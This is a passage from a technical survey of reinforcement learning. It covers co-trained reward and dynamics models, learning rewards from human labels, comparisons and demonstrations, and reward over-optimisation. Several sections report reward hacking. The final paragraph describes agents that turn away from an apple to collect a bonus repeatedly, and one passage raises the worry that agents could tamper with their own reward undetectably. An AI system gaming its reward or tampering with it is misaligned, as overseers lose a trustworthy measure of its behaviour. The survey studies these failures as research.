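In Shooter, the broken explosion now appears in the training data with a reward of 20. If the same broken screen follows a bullseye in some rollouts and an outer hit in others, the reward model has to predict a value in between.

The program must be able to reset the real environment to chosen starting points. This is easy in a video game and usually hard with a physical robot.

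### Three versions of Shooter

Talvitie tested the method on three versions of the game, with 50 trials of each combination of models. The planner used 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each action. The three reward models were the hand-written one, one trained on real screens, and one trained on pairs. Talvitie trained the dynamics model with either DAgger-MC, which uses only real screens, or Hallucinated DAgger-MC, which also uses the model's own predicted screens. The table shows the results with Hallucinated DAgger-MC.

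| Version of the game | Hand-written reward | Trained on real screens | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dynamics model can be exact | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than hand-written | About as good as planning with a perfect model |
| The bullseyes move from side to side | Much better than DAgger-MC | Better still | Best |
| The pixel block is too small | Fails | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

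In the first version, each pixel prediction uses a 7-by-7 block, which is large enough for an exact model. DAgger-MC with the hand-written reward does about as well as planning with a perfect model. Hallucinated DAgger-MC does slightly worse because its training data is noisier, and the hand-written reward depends on exact patterns that the model's imperfect screens often lack. Even the reward model trained on real screens does better than the hand-written reward, because it happens to generalise well to the imperfect screens.

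In the second version, the model cannot predict where the bullseyes will move, because it uses only the current screen and one screen doesn't show their direction. The resulting errors build up, and DAgger-MC fails. Even there, training the reward model on pairs brings DAgger-MC above a random policy.

In the third version, training the dynamics model on its own predictions keeps its rollouts stable, but the model still can't give the explosions the right shape. A reward function that checks for real explosions therefore still misses hits. Changing only the reward model improves the agent from failing to performing nearly as well as it would with a perfect model.

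This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the conditions were favourable. The exploration distribution came from the optimal policy, which a real learner would not have. The reward model also used patterns of 3 by 3 pixels, which can represent the game's true reward exactly.

### Two models that depend on each other

A reward model trained on pairs is correct only for the dynamics model that produced them. Suppose the arm's dynamics model always predicts positions 2 cm too far along the rail. The pairs then match a reward of 1 with predicted positions around 62 cm, so the reward model learns to reward 62 cm. If retraining on new data later removes the error, a policy trained with the old reward model will stop outside the tolerance. Each new dynamics model therefore needs new pairs.

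The choice of dynamics model also limits how good the reward model can be. Suppose one model of Shooter gets nearly every pixel right but draws the same explosion for a bullseye and an outer hit. If the two are equally common, the best reward for that screen is 15, which is wrong by 5 every time. A second model gets many more pixels wrong but draws two different explosions. A reward model can learn to assign each explosion the correct reward, so the second dynamics model and its reward model are the better pair, even though the dynamics model is less accurate.

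In principle, a program could adjust both models together to reduce the paired reward error. MuZero comes close, training its dynamics only through predictions of reward, value and policy. Talvitie expects reward sequences to be harder to learn from than states, especially when rewards are sparse. Hallucinated DAgger-MC therefore trains the dynamics model to predict states, then fits the reward model to that dynamics model. Training the dynamics then doesn't depend on the reward model, but the program may miss the best pair of models.

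### Dynamics models trained to help the policy

Other researchers have kept the reward fixed and changed how they train the dynamics model, so that a model with limited capacity gets the most useful things right.

D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, present a method called GAMPS that gives some recorded transitions more weight than others. The weight of the transition at step $t$ is

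$$\omega_t = \gamma^t\,\rho_t \sum_{l=0}^{t}\big\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_l \mid s_l)\big\rVert$$

$\rho_t$ is how many times more likely the current policy is to choose the recorded actions up to step $t$ than the policy that collected the data. The sum measures how strongly the probabilities of those actions depend on the policy's parameters. A transition therefore gets a high weight if the current policy is likely to reach it through actions whose probabilities depend strongly on those parameters. GAMPS uses the model only to estimate the return from recorded states and actions, and assumes the reward is known.

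One test used a 5-by-5 grid in which each movement command has opposite effects in the upper and lower areas. The dynamics model received only the action, not the position, so it could describe only one area correctly. The policy could improve only in the upper area, because its behaviour in the lower one was fixed. Ordinary training gives more weight to frequent transitions, but GAMPS gave little weight to transitions where the policy could not improve. GAMPS outperformed ordinary model training and two model-free methods at every amount of data tested. It also did best in a minigolf game with a simple linear model and on a simulated swimming robot with a small neural network.

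Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, train the model to reproduce the policy gradient itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert \nabla_\theta J_{\text{real}} - \nabla_\theta J_{\text{model}} \big\rVert^2$$

The first gradient comes from real rollouts and the second from rollouts in the model. The main version uses a critic trained on real data for both gradients.

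The benefit of gradient matching depended on the model's capacity. On a problem with three states, restricting the size of the model's parameters made policies from an ordinary model much worse but had little effect on those from the gradient-matching model. Without the restriction, the two did about equally well. On a simulated running robot, gradient matching did better than the ordinary model with a small network but worse with one of the usual size. It also did better when the observations contained irrelevant numbers, although the ordinary model learned faster on a simple control problem without them.

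#### A penalty for unrealistic transitions

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the policy and the dynamics model on a single objective. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, and the policy's reward becomes approximately

$$\tilde r = \log r + \log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

where $C$ is the classifier's probability that the transition is real. In theory, with a perfect classifier, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return.

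This differs from Talvitie's answer on what reward a model-generated state should get. If the classifier gives a transition a 1% probability of being real, the penalty is −4.6, while the logarithm of a reward of 20 is 3.0. In Shooter, the penalty would discourage the agent from hitting bullseyes, because the model always draws their explosions wrong. Training on pairs would preserve the 20 points. The penalty makes more sense when the predicted reward for an unrealistic transition is also wrong.

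The dynamics model is trained to produce transitions that look real and lead to high returns, so it is optimistic by design. The ideal model multiplies each trajectory's true probability by its return and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two equally likely outcomes have returns of 3 and 1, it gives the better one a probability of 0.75. The penalty compensates for this optimism, so the objective in this example equals $\log 2$, the logarithm of the true average return.

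On a 10-by-10 grid with random movements, the method learned faster than an ordinary algorithm that used the correct dynamics. In another grid, the model was too coarse to represent the obstacles, so without the penalty the agent tried to walk through a wall. Adding the penalty kept the policy away from squares where the model's predictions were wrong.

On continuous robot tasks, however, the penalty discouraged exploration and lowered performance. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new training for the dynamics model, so the guarantee no longer applied. This version roughly matched MBPO on three walking and running tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. In a pushing task, the optimistic model predicted that the puck would move towards the robot arm before the arm touched it.

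### What such training gives up

A model trained only to improve control can't make full use of its data. Talvitie points out that when an agent has seen little reward, it may be unclear how to improve the policy, but the agent can still learn to predict states. In gradient matching, for example, if every recorded reward is zero, a critic that fits the data predicts zero everywhere. The two gradients being matched are then both zero, so every dynamics model gets a perfect score.

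GAMPS avoids this problem because its weights do not depend on the reward. But as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, a few trajectories can get most of the weight, so the model effectively learns from less data.

These models are also likely to transfer poorly to new rewards. Nagabandi and colleagues could choose their four-legged robot's task after training because they had trained its dynamics model on all the data equally. A model that leaves out whatever the current policy does not need should be less flexible.

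The little direct evidence available does not support this worry. Eysenbach and colleagues reused their optimistic dynamics for other tasks on the 10-by-10 grid. This sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original one and did not slow learning on dissimilar ones. However, the model had enough capacity to represent the grid's true dynamics, so it did not have to trade accuracy in one part of the environment for accuracy in another.

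### Robot world models that predict success for failing actions

Recent video world models have far more capacity than the models in Shooter, but they have a related problem. They train mostly on successful demonstrations, so they can predict success even for actions that fail.

If a dynamics model predicts the same image of a lifted cup for a good grasp and a bad one, a reward model whose only input is the image must give both the same score. Training the reward model on pairs could lower that score to the average success rate, but separating the two grasps requires changing the dynamics model.

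*WMPO* (2025) fine-tunes the world model on rollouts of the policy it will help improve, including failed ones. The policy then trains entirely inside the world model. The program generates a group of imagined rollouts from each real starting image, and a classifier trained on real clips labels each rollout a success or a failure. The policy learns from the differences within a group, so the program discards any group in which every rollout gets the same label.

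On four simulated assembly and stacking tasks, the starting policy succeeded 33.6% of the time. WMPO raised this to 47.1% with 128 real rollouts and 57.6% with 1,280. DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of recorded successes and failures, reached 37.3% and 42.4% with the same data. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece over a peg with 5 mm of clearance, WMPO succeeded in 70% of 30 attempts, compared with 60% for DPO and 53% for the starting policy. The gap between WMPO and DPO is only three attempts. These comparisons test the whole method, so they do not isolate the effect of training the world model on failures.

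WMPO's scoring rule also makes false successes more likely in long rollouts, because a rollout counts as successful if any one of its clips passes the threshold. If each clip had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly passing, 26% of failed rollouts with 300 clips would count as successes. The true figure should be lower, because neighbouring clips overlap and their errors tend to occur together.

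Fine-tuning on the policy's own rollouts covers only the situations in those rollouts. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched 12,016 valid test conditions in a simulated pushing task for severe prediction errors. With 64 trials per search, random sampling found an error above their threshold in 10.9% of searches, while a targeted method found one in 54.7%. They looked for any severe prediction error, not specifically for false successes. But policy search is also a targeted search, and it favours errors that raise the predicted reward.

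#### Measuring failure insensitivity

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four released robot world models from two families, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World. They call a model *failure-insensitive* if its predictions do not distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail in the same situation.

Cosmos Policy predicts a value for each sequence of actions, with higher values meaning success is more likely. On one set of simulated tasks, the released model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for the successful ones they were based on, so the predictions were almost unrelated to the outcome.

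A likely reason is that each situation in the training data usually comes with only one sequence of actions. A model can then fit every recorded outcome without using the actions. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified predictor, but the proof does not show that the released models learned this way.

Their repair, CureWM, creates the missing comparisons. It changes the actions in a successful demonstration from some point on, for example by releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. A simulator or real robot then executes the changed actions, which shows whether they fail. CureWM fine-tunes the world model on both the failures and the attempts that still succeeded, without changing the model's design or training objective.

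The next table compares a model fine-tuned on the original data with one repaired by CureWM. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The changed demonstrations used for training came only from the Goal tasks.

| Task set | Failures valued above 0.5 | AUROC | Successes valued at 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
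| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

On LIBERO-10 (last row), the model rarely overvalues a failure, but only because it gives nearly everything a low value, so the first measure is not enough on its own. The Goal result is also less general than it looks, since only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations missing from the original training data. Three further training runs were less successful, with up to 43% of the Goal failures valued above 0.5.

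Training on failures from changed demonstrations separated the values of failing and successful actions more than training on the robot policy's own failures did. Xu and colleagues compared 140 new failures of each kind. The policy's failures lowered the average value of failing actions from 0.594 to 0.545, but they also lowered that of successful actions from 0.597 to 0.559. The changed demonstrations lowered the average for failing actions to 0.463 and for successful actions only to 0.587. Correct labels also mattered. When the researchers labelled every changed demonstration a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the average value of successful actions fell to 0.147.

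The test on a real robot arm, which had to pick up and place a cup, compared images predicted by Ctrl-World with recordings of a success and a failure. A model fine-tuned only on successes made predictions closer to the success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30. Three people who did not know which model had made each prediction also judged 15 of the failing sequences. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the predictions made before the CureWM repair and in none made after it.

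Better predictions have not yet led to better control. Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, and its average success rate on the four simulated task sets was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% without it. On a separate set of kitchen tasks, training on failed grasps roughly quadrupled the difference in value between original and changed actions, but successful drawer openings fell from 28 to 17 out of 30.

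## Can a reward learned from people capture what they want?

When a task has no reward formula or sensor to score it, people can demonstrate the task, label what they observe as good or bad, or compare two trajectories. Each kind of data needs a different objective for fitting the reward model.

### What the learner fits

With labels, the learner trains a classifier by maximising $\sum \log p(c \mid s)$, where $c$ is the label a person gave to state $s$. It then turns the classifier into a reward by giving each class a fixed value $R_c$:

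$$\hat r(s) = \sum_c p(c \mid s)\, R_c$$

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) classified states as good, neutral or unsafe. In one task these classes had rewards of 1, 0 and −10, so a state with a 90% probability of being good and a 10% probability of being unsafe has a reward of −0.1. A success classifier like the one in WoVR applies the same idea with two classes.

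With comparisons, a person watches two clips and picks the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of picking the first clip depends on the difference between the clips' total rewards:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

If two clips have total rewards of 3 and 1, the person picks the first clip 88% of the time. The learner adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the totals affects the choice, so comparing clips of equal length cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step.

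Demonstrations contain no judgements, so the learner has to explain the actions instead. It assumes that the demonstrator picks better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

with $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The learner searches for the reward that maximises $\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the demonstrated actions. The dynamics $P$ appear inside $Q$, since the value of an action depends on where it leads. A learner with the wrong dynamics can therefore infer the wrong reward from perfect demonstrations.

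### What the demonstrator wanted and what they believed

Demonstrations are also poor data for learning dynamics, because skilled people mostly visit the states they want to be in. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore estimate the reward and the dynamics together. Their method, SERD, distinguishes the true dynamics from the demonstrator's beliefs about them. It maximises

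$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_R, \theta_B) + \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t;\, \theta_T)\Big]$$

where $\theta_R$ describes the reward, $\theta_B$ the believed dynamics and $\theta_T$ the true dynamics. The demonstrator chooses actions according to beliefs, so $\theta_B$ appears in the first term. What happens next depends on the real world, so $\theta_T$ appears in the second.

The first term can provide information about unrecorded transitions. In the paper's experiment, an agent crosses a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeds 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. If demonstrators keep taking long detours around the forest, they probably expect it to be hard to cross, so their routes are evidence about the forest even if few of them enter it.

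Herman and colleagues compared SERD with two earlier methods that estimated the dynamics from the recorded transitions alone. SERD recovered the dynamics and the policy more accurately and needed far fewer demonstrations. It also did better when they transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map. But in this experiment they assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so $\theta_B$ and $\theta_T$ were the same. This removed the hardest part of the problem and let both terms contribute to a single estimate.

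A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose the arm has two states, away from the target and at the target, and the demonstrator chooses once whether to push or wait. Waiting earns nothing. Reaching the target is worth $g$, and the demonstrator believes a push will reach it with probability $q$. Pushing is then worth $qg$, and the demonstrator pushes with probability $1/(1+e^{-qg})$. The demonstrator pushes in 88% of the recordings, so $qg = 2$.

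| Explanation | Worth of the target, $g$ | Believed chance that a push works, $q$ | Predicted rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reward, confident demonstrator | 2.5 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Large reward, doubtful demonstrator | 4 | 0.5 | 88% |

No number of further demonstrations of this choice can distinguish the two explanations, but they can imply different behaviour if the robot changes. Suppose the engineer replaces the motor with one that always reaches the target, but using it subtracts 3 from the reward. The robot should wait if the first explanation is right, because pushing would lose 0.5, and push if the second is right, because pushing would gain 1.

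Recording the outcomes doesn't settle the matter either. If pushes work 80% of the time, that reveals the true dynamics, and the demonstrator may still have expected 50%. To choose the first explanation, the learner has to *assume* that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct, as Herman and colleagues did. Without that assumption it needs other data:

- The engineer can ask the demonstrator how often they expect a push to work.
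- The demonstrator can repeat the task with a motor that they know always works and that costs nothing. They would then push 92% of the time if $g = 2.5$ and 98% if $g = 4$. In 100 demonstrations, that is a difference between about eight waits and two.
- The engineer can measure one of the rewards independently, for example by finding out what cost the demonstrator would accept to reach the target for certain.

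The example also assumes a particular level of randomness in the demonstrator's choices. A more random demonstrator would produce the same 88% with a larger $g$. Potential-based shaping doesn't change action probabilities in the original environment, so one cannot tell from demonstrations there whether the true reward includes a shaping term.

Changing the environment also helps when learning a reward from comparisons. *CRED* (2026) designs the environment along with the trajectories it asks people to compare. The dynamics determine which trajectories are feasible, and therefore which differences in reward a comparison can reveal.

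### Asking about behaviour before trying it

A person judging a clip can see what happened and doesn't need to predict the effect of an action, so their judgment doesn't mix what they want with what they believe the action will do. But if all the clips come from the robot's own experience, the robot has to drive off a cliff before it can learn that doing so is bad.

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, makes the clips with a learned dynamics model instead. The program imagines a trajectory, a person labels it, and the program retrains the reward model and imagines another. Once the person is satisfied, a planner uses both models to control the real agent. The program looks for four kinds of trajectory:

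- **Uncertain.** Four classifiers trained from different random starting points disagree about the labels, so an answer is likely to change the reward model.
- **High predicted reward.** If the reward model is wrong about what is good, the person sees the mistake before the agent acts on it.
- **Low predicted reward.** These add examples of danger, which ordinary behaviour rarely provides.
- **Novel.** The trajectory is far from anything the person has labelled.

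Each search maximises a score $J$ for one of these properties, plus a term for realism:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. A small $\lambda$ allows unlikely but informative trajectories, while a large one keeps them close to the model's training data. The search is first-order, so it follows the gradient of the reward model.

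Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain why unusual cases are worth asking people about. A train is heading for some people and can be diverted onto a side track, which may also have people on it. A rule that minimises deaths and a rule against diverting harm onto others agree whenever the side track is empty or holds more people than the main one. To tell the two rules apart, the learner has to ask about the rarer case in which the side track holds fewer people but is not empty.

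The ReQueST experiments used simulated users, whose labels came from the true reward function. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST identified every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent always avoided the trap. Agents trained only on labels for real trajectories from the training environment never learned about the trap, and 75% of their runs ended in it.

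The test favoured ReQueST. It used a hand-written dynamics model, and each question could place the agent anywhere on the map, even somewhere it couldn't reach. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. The image-based racing game is more informative because its dynamics were learned. In that game, ReQueST clearly beat random imagined trajectories, and leaving out the low-reward questions hurt performance most. Only realistic questions worked well, since people would struggle to label the others.

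### Real people and blurry apples

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, which it saw from its own viewpoint. In one version it could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. Labelling took only 10 hours. The labeller drew a curve over each imagined clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, instead of choosing a class. The first 500 clips used random actions. The program made the other 200 by following the reward model's gradient, through the dynamics model, towards the highest or lowest predicted reward.

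The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. A standard model-free agent ate all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, counting those of the contractors while exploring.

Rewards learned from drawn curves worked much better than those learned from class labels. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so a classifier had very few positive examples to learn from, and the agent trained with it barely managed to eat one apple. Rahtz and colleagues also suspected that a sparse reward gave policy search little gradient to follow, although their classifiers were too poor to test this.

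Most failures came from the dynamics model. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long rollouts could degrade into a jumble of colours, so the predicted reward fluctuated too. Labellers were told to draw zero when a clip was too blurry to follow. If the dynamics model blurred a fall beyond recognition, the reward model would therefore learn that the fall was neutral.

People can also reward the dynamics model's errors. *RENEW* gives the example of a maze in which the model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Someone asked which trajectory does the task better may pick the impossible one. *RENEW* therefore asks which trajectory looks more realistic, and uses the answers to correct the dynamics model. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, with questions concentrated where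 the model was uncertain. Learning the dynamics from scratch this way was far less efficient, taking about a million comparisons to match the accuracy from 1,000 recorded transitions. The labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so more might be needed from real people.

Another weakness of ReQueST is that the person has to wait while the program searches for each new set of questions. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives around inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, sometimes crashing on purpose. The program cuts the recordings into clips, and the person compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice.

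The reason a person gives for preferring a clip changes the training target. An ordinary preference might count as a 75% probability of choosing the better clip, and a preference on safety grounds as 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit for 75% is a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in total reward. For 100%, no finite difference is large enough, so training keeps increasing the difference. In experiments with real users in a racing game, letting a person create the clips greatly reduced the computation, and safety reasons could make driving safer, though they sometimes worsened performance. In the simplest version, two unsafe clips count as equally good, so the reward model doesn't learn that grazing the grass is better than staying on it.

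### Why a better search finds worse errors

Suppose a reward model scores some options, and each score is the option's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program picks the option with the highest score. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average error makes up half of the chosen option's score.

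The example can also include a rarer kind of error. Each option then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being "broken", meaning that the reward model scores it 10 although its true quality is 0.

| Options searched | Winner's score, ordinary errors | Winner's true quality, ordinary errors | Winner's true quality, with broken options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
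| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ordinary errors, searching through more options still improves quality, although the score increasingly exaggerates the improvement. With broken options, quality rises at first and then collapses. The reward model is the same in every row and is right about the same share of options, but a search through 10 options almost never includes a broken one, while a search through 10,000 nearly always includes one and selects it.

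Researchers have measured this effect, which they call *over-optimisation*, most carefully in language models, where the policy writes a response and a reward model trained on comparisons scores it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that experiments usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model. This model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and later measures how good the optimised policy really is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this setup in 2023. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found over-optimisation both when they trained the policy by reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of several responses.

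They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence $K$, which describes how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the original policy. The gold reward first rose in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and then fell. The example above follows the same curve at first. Picking the best of 100 options corresponds to a $K$ of about 3.6, and the best of 10,000 to about 8.2. If quality were proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, it would grow by a factor of 1.51 between the two. In the column with ordinary errors, it grows by a factor of 1.54.

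Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data changes this. They model each response as having a normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the original one, where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. A policy has no information about any others, so the most it can do is pick the best relevant response among those.

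In the largest experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. If the labels for one prompt give no information about the others, $p$ is 0.001 and the second term is 6.4, so moving the policy beyond $K = 6.4$ would bring no further benefit. Ten times as many labels would raise the ceiling by only 17%. A square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains and fitted better than the alternatives for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

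This indicates when the gains should stop, but not how bad a policy becomes if optimisation continues. That depends on the reward model's largest errors, as in the last column of the table. The gold model is also only a stand-in for true quality. If it shares a bias with the smaller model, the experiment treats that bias as quality.

### Penalties, fresh labels and limits

One remedy is to lower an option's score when several reward models disagree about it. Suppose the final score is the average of four models' scores minus their standard deviation. A broken option that scores 10, 0, 0 and 0 then gets −1.8, well below an ordinary option that scores about 2.5 with all four. ReQueST instead seeks out disagreement to decide what to ask people about. A program can do both, seeking uncertain behaviour when a person will label it and avoiding it when the robot will carry it out.

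The penalty does not correct errors that the models share. If all four give the broken option a 10, its score stays at 10. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same labels. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer longer responses, and that reward models learn this preference. More models trained on the same comparisons would learn it too. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

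Fresh labels can correct shared errors if people label what the current policy produces. When about ten of 10,000 options are broken and those ten have the highest scores, a person who checks the ten top-scoring options will find most of them, while checking ten at random will find one only about 1% of the time. ReQueST applies the same check before the agent acts, by having people label cases with high predicted reward. In one early navigation round, this exposed a reward model that had wrongly extrapolated reward beyond the goal.

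*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of labelling and training with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left the policy less room to improve. A policy that continues from the previous round can keep behaviour it learned from errors that the new reward model no longer makes.

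The third remedy is to limit how far the policy may move, usually with a penalty on $K$, so that its behaviour stays close to the reward model's training data. In the example, stopping at 100 options gives a quality of 1.60 instead of 0. But a limit blocks good changes as well as bad ones, and without broken options the full search would have reached 2.72. The policy also needs a reasonable starting point to stay close to. Language models have one, but a robot arm that begins with random forces does not unless it first learns from demonstrations.

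None of these remedies makes unlimited optimisation safe. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues showing that, apart from trivial cases, a substitute reward is guaranteed not to mislead a policy search only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

### Reading the reward from a stated goal

A program can predict reward by comparing a description of the world with a description of the goal, without training on judgements for each task. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in text environments with a method called StateFactory. A language model turns each observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table and whose temperature is hot. It turns the goal into a similar list and updates that list as the task proceeds.

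For each object in the goal, the program finds the best match in the current state. It scores the match by multiplying the similarity of the two objects' names by the average similarity of their attributes. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, and the mug is hot but on the table. If "table" and "cabinet" have a similarity of 0.2, the mug's score is $(1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$.

The researchers tested reward predictions on 2,454 trajectories from five environments, including household tasks, simulated science experiments and online shopping. They measured the error as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards along a trajectory. An error of 0 means perfect correlation, and 0.71 means none.

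Reward models trained on one environment did well there and badly elsewhere. The one trained on household tasks had an error of 0.21 on those tasks (a correlation of about 0.91) but 0.62 on shopping (about 0.24). Across the benchmark, errors rose by 138% in unfamiliar environments. Training on all five environments reduced the overall error to 0.28.

StateFactory came close to that, at about 0.30, without any training on these environments. Its error was 60% lower than that of an existing trained critic, but only 8% lower than that of a language model that judged progress directly. So most of the ability to generalise seems to come from the language model, and the structured description adds a little. Using StateFactory's rewards to choose among actions raised success rates by 21.64% on household tasks and 12.40% on science tasks, compared with a policy that acted without planning.

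The benchmark's true rewards also have limitations. On expert trajectories, the reward is the fraction of steps completed, so a difficult step counts as the same amount of progress as a routine one. The reward depends only on the objects in the goal, so if the robot breaks a plate on its way to the cabinet, the score for the mug doesn't change. Someone would have to think of the plate in advance and add it to the goal, which is the difficulty that learned rewards are supposed to avoid.

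### Learned or written?

An engineer who writes the arm's reward as a formula can see why 59.5 cm scores higher than 58.5 cm, and can correct the formula by changing a line. Nobody can read a neural reward model with millions of parameters this way. A hand-written reward also needs no labels and doesn't change when the training data does.

But a designer could read the formula for a written reward without seeing what behaviour it favours, such as that the bonus for moving towards the target rewards the arm for shuttling back and forth. Written rewards are also substitutes for what people want, and a strong search finds their errors just as it finds those of a learned model. The case for learning a reward is strongest when people can recognise good behaviour but can't describe it. For example, Rahtz and colleagues' reward model estimated the distance to an apple from an image, which would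 be hard to do with a hand-written rule.

Rahtz and colleagues inspected their learned reward by steering the agent through the learned simulator by hand while watching a graph of the predicted reward. They could see where the reward model ignored an apple. This inspection gave them a better sense of the reward model's quality than its error on held-out labels, which correlated poorly with the agent's performance, but it was too slow for comparing many models. They instead chose their settings by testing agents in the real environment, and acknowledged that this would not be an option where mistakes are dangerous.

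Inspecting a learned reward through the agent's behaviour also relies on people recognising bad outcomes. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could do this for tasks such as running a public transport system, where the consequences take a long time to appear. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future agents could tamper with their own reward in ways that people can't detect. In either case, more labels of the same kind would make the reward model reproduce people's mistaken judgements more accurately.

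Roy (2024) concludes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no method suits every application and that designers have to choose tools to fit each one. Many designers will combine the two approaches. Roy also develops constraints as a more direct way to state some requirements. For the arm, an engineer could write the speed limit as a constraint and learn a reward for careful stopping from an operator's comparisons.

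Combining hand-written and learned rewards needs care. In the apple task, the labellers' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 for eating it. The bonus applied whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. Some agents learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away until it left their view, and then turn back to collect the bonus again. The rule was simple, but it relied on a learned score that depended on where the agent was looking as well as on whether the apple was still there.
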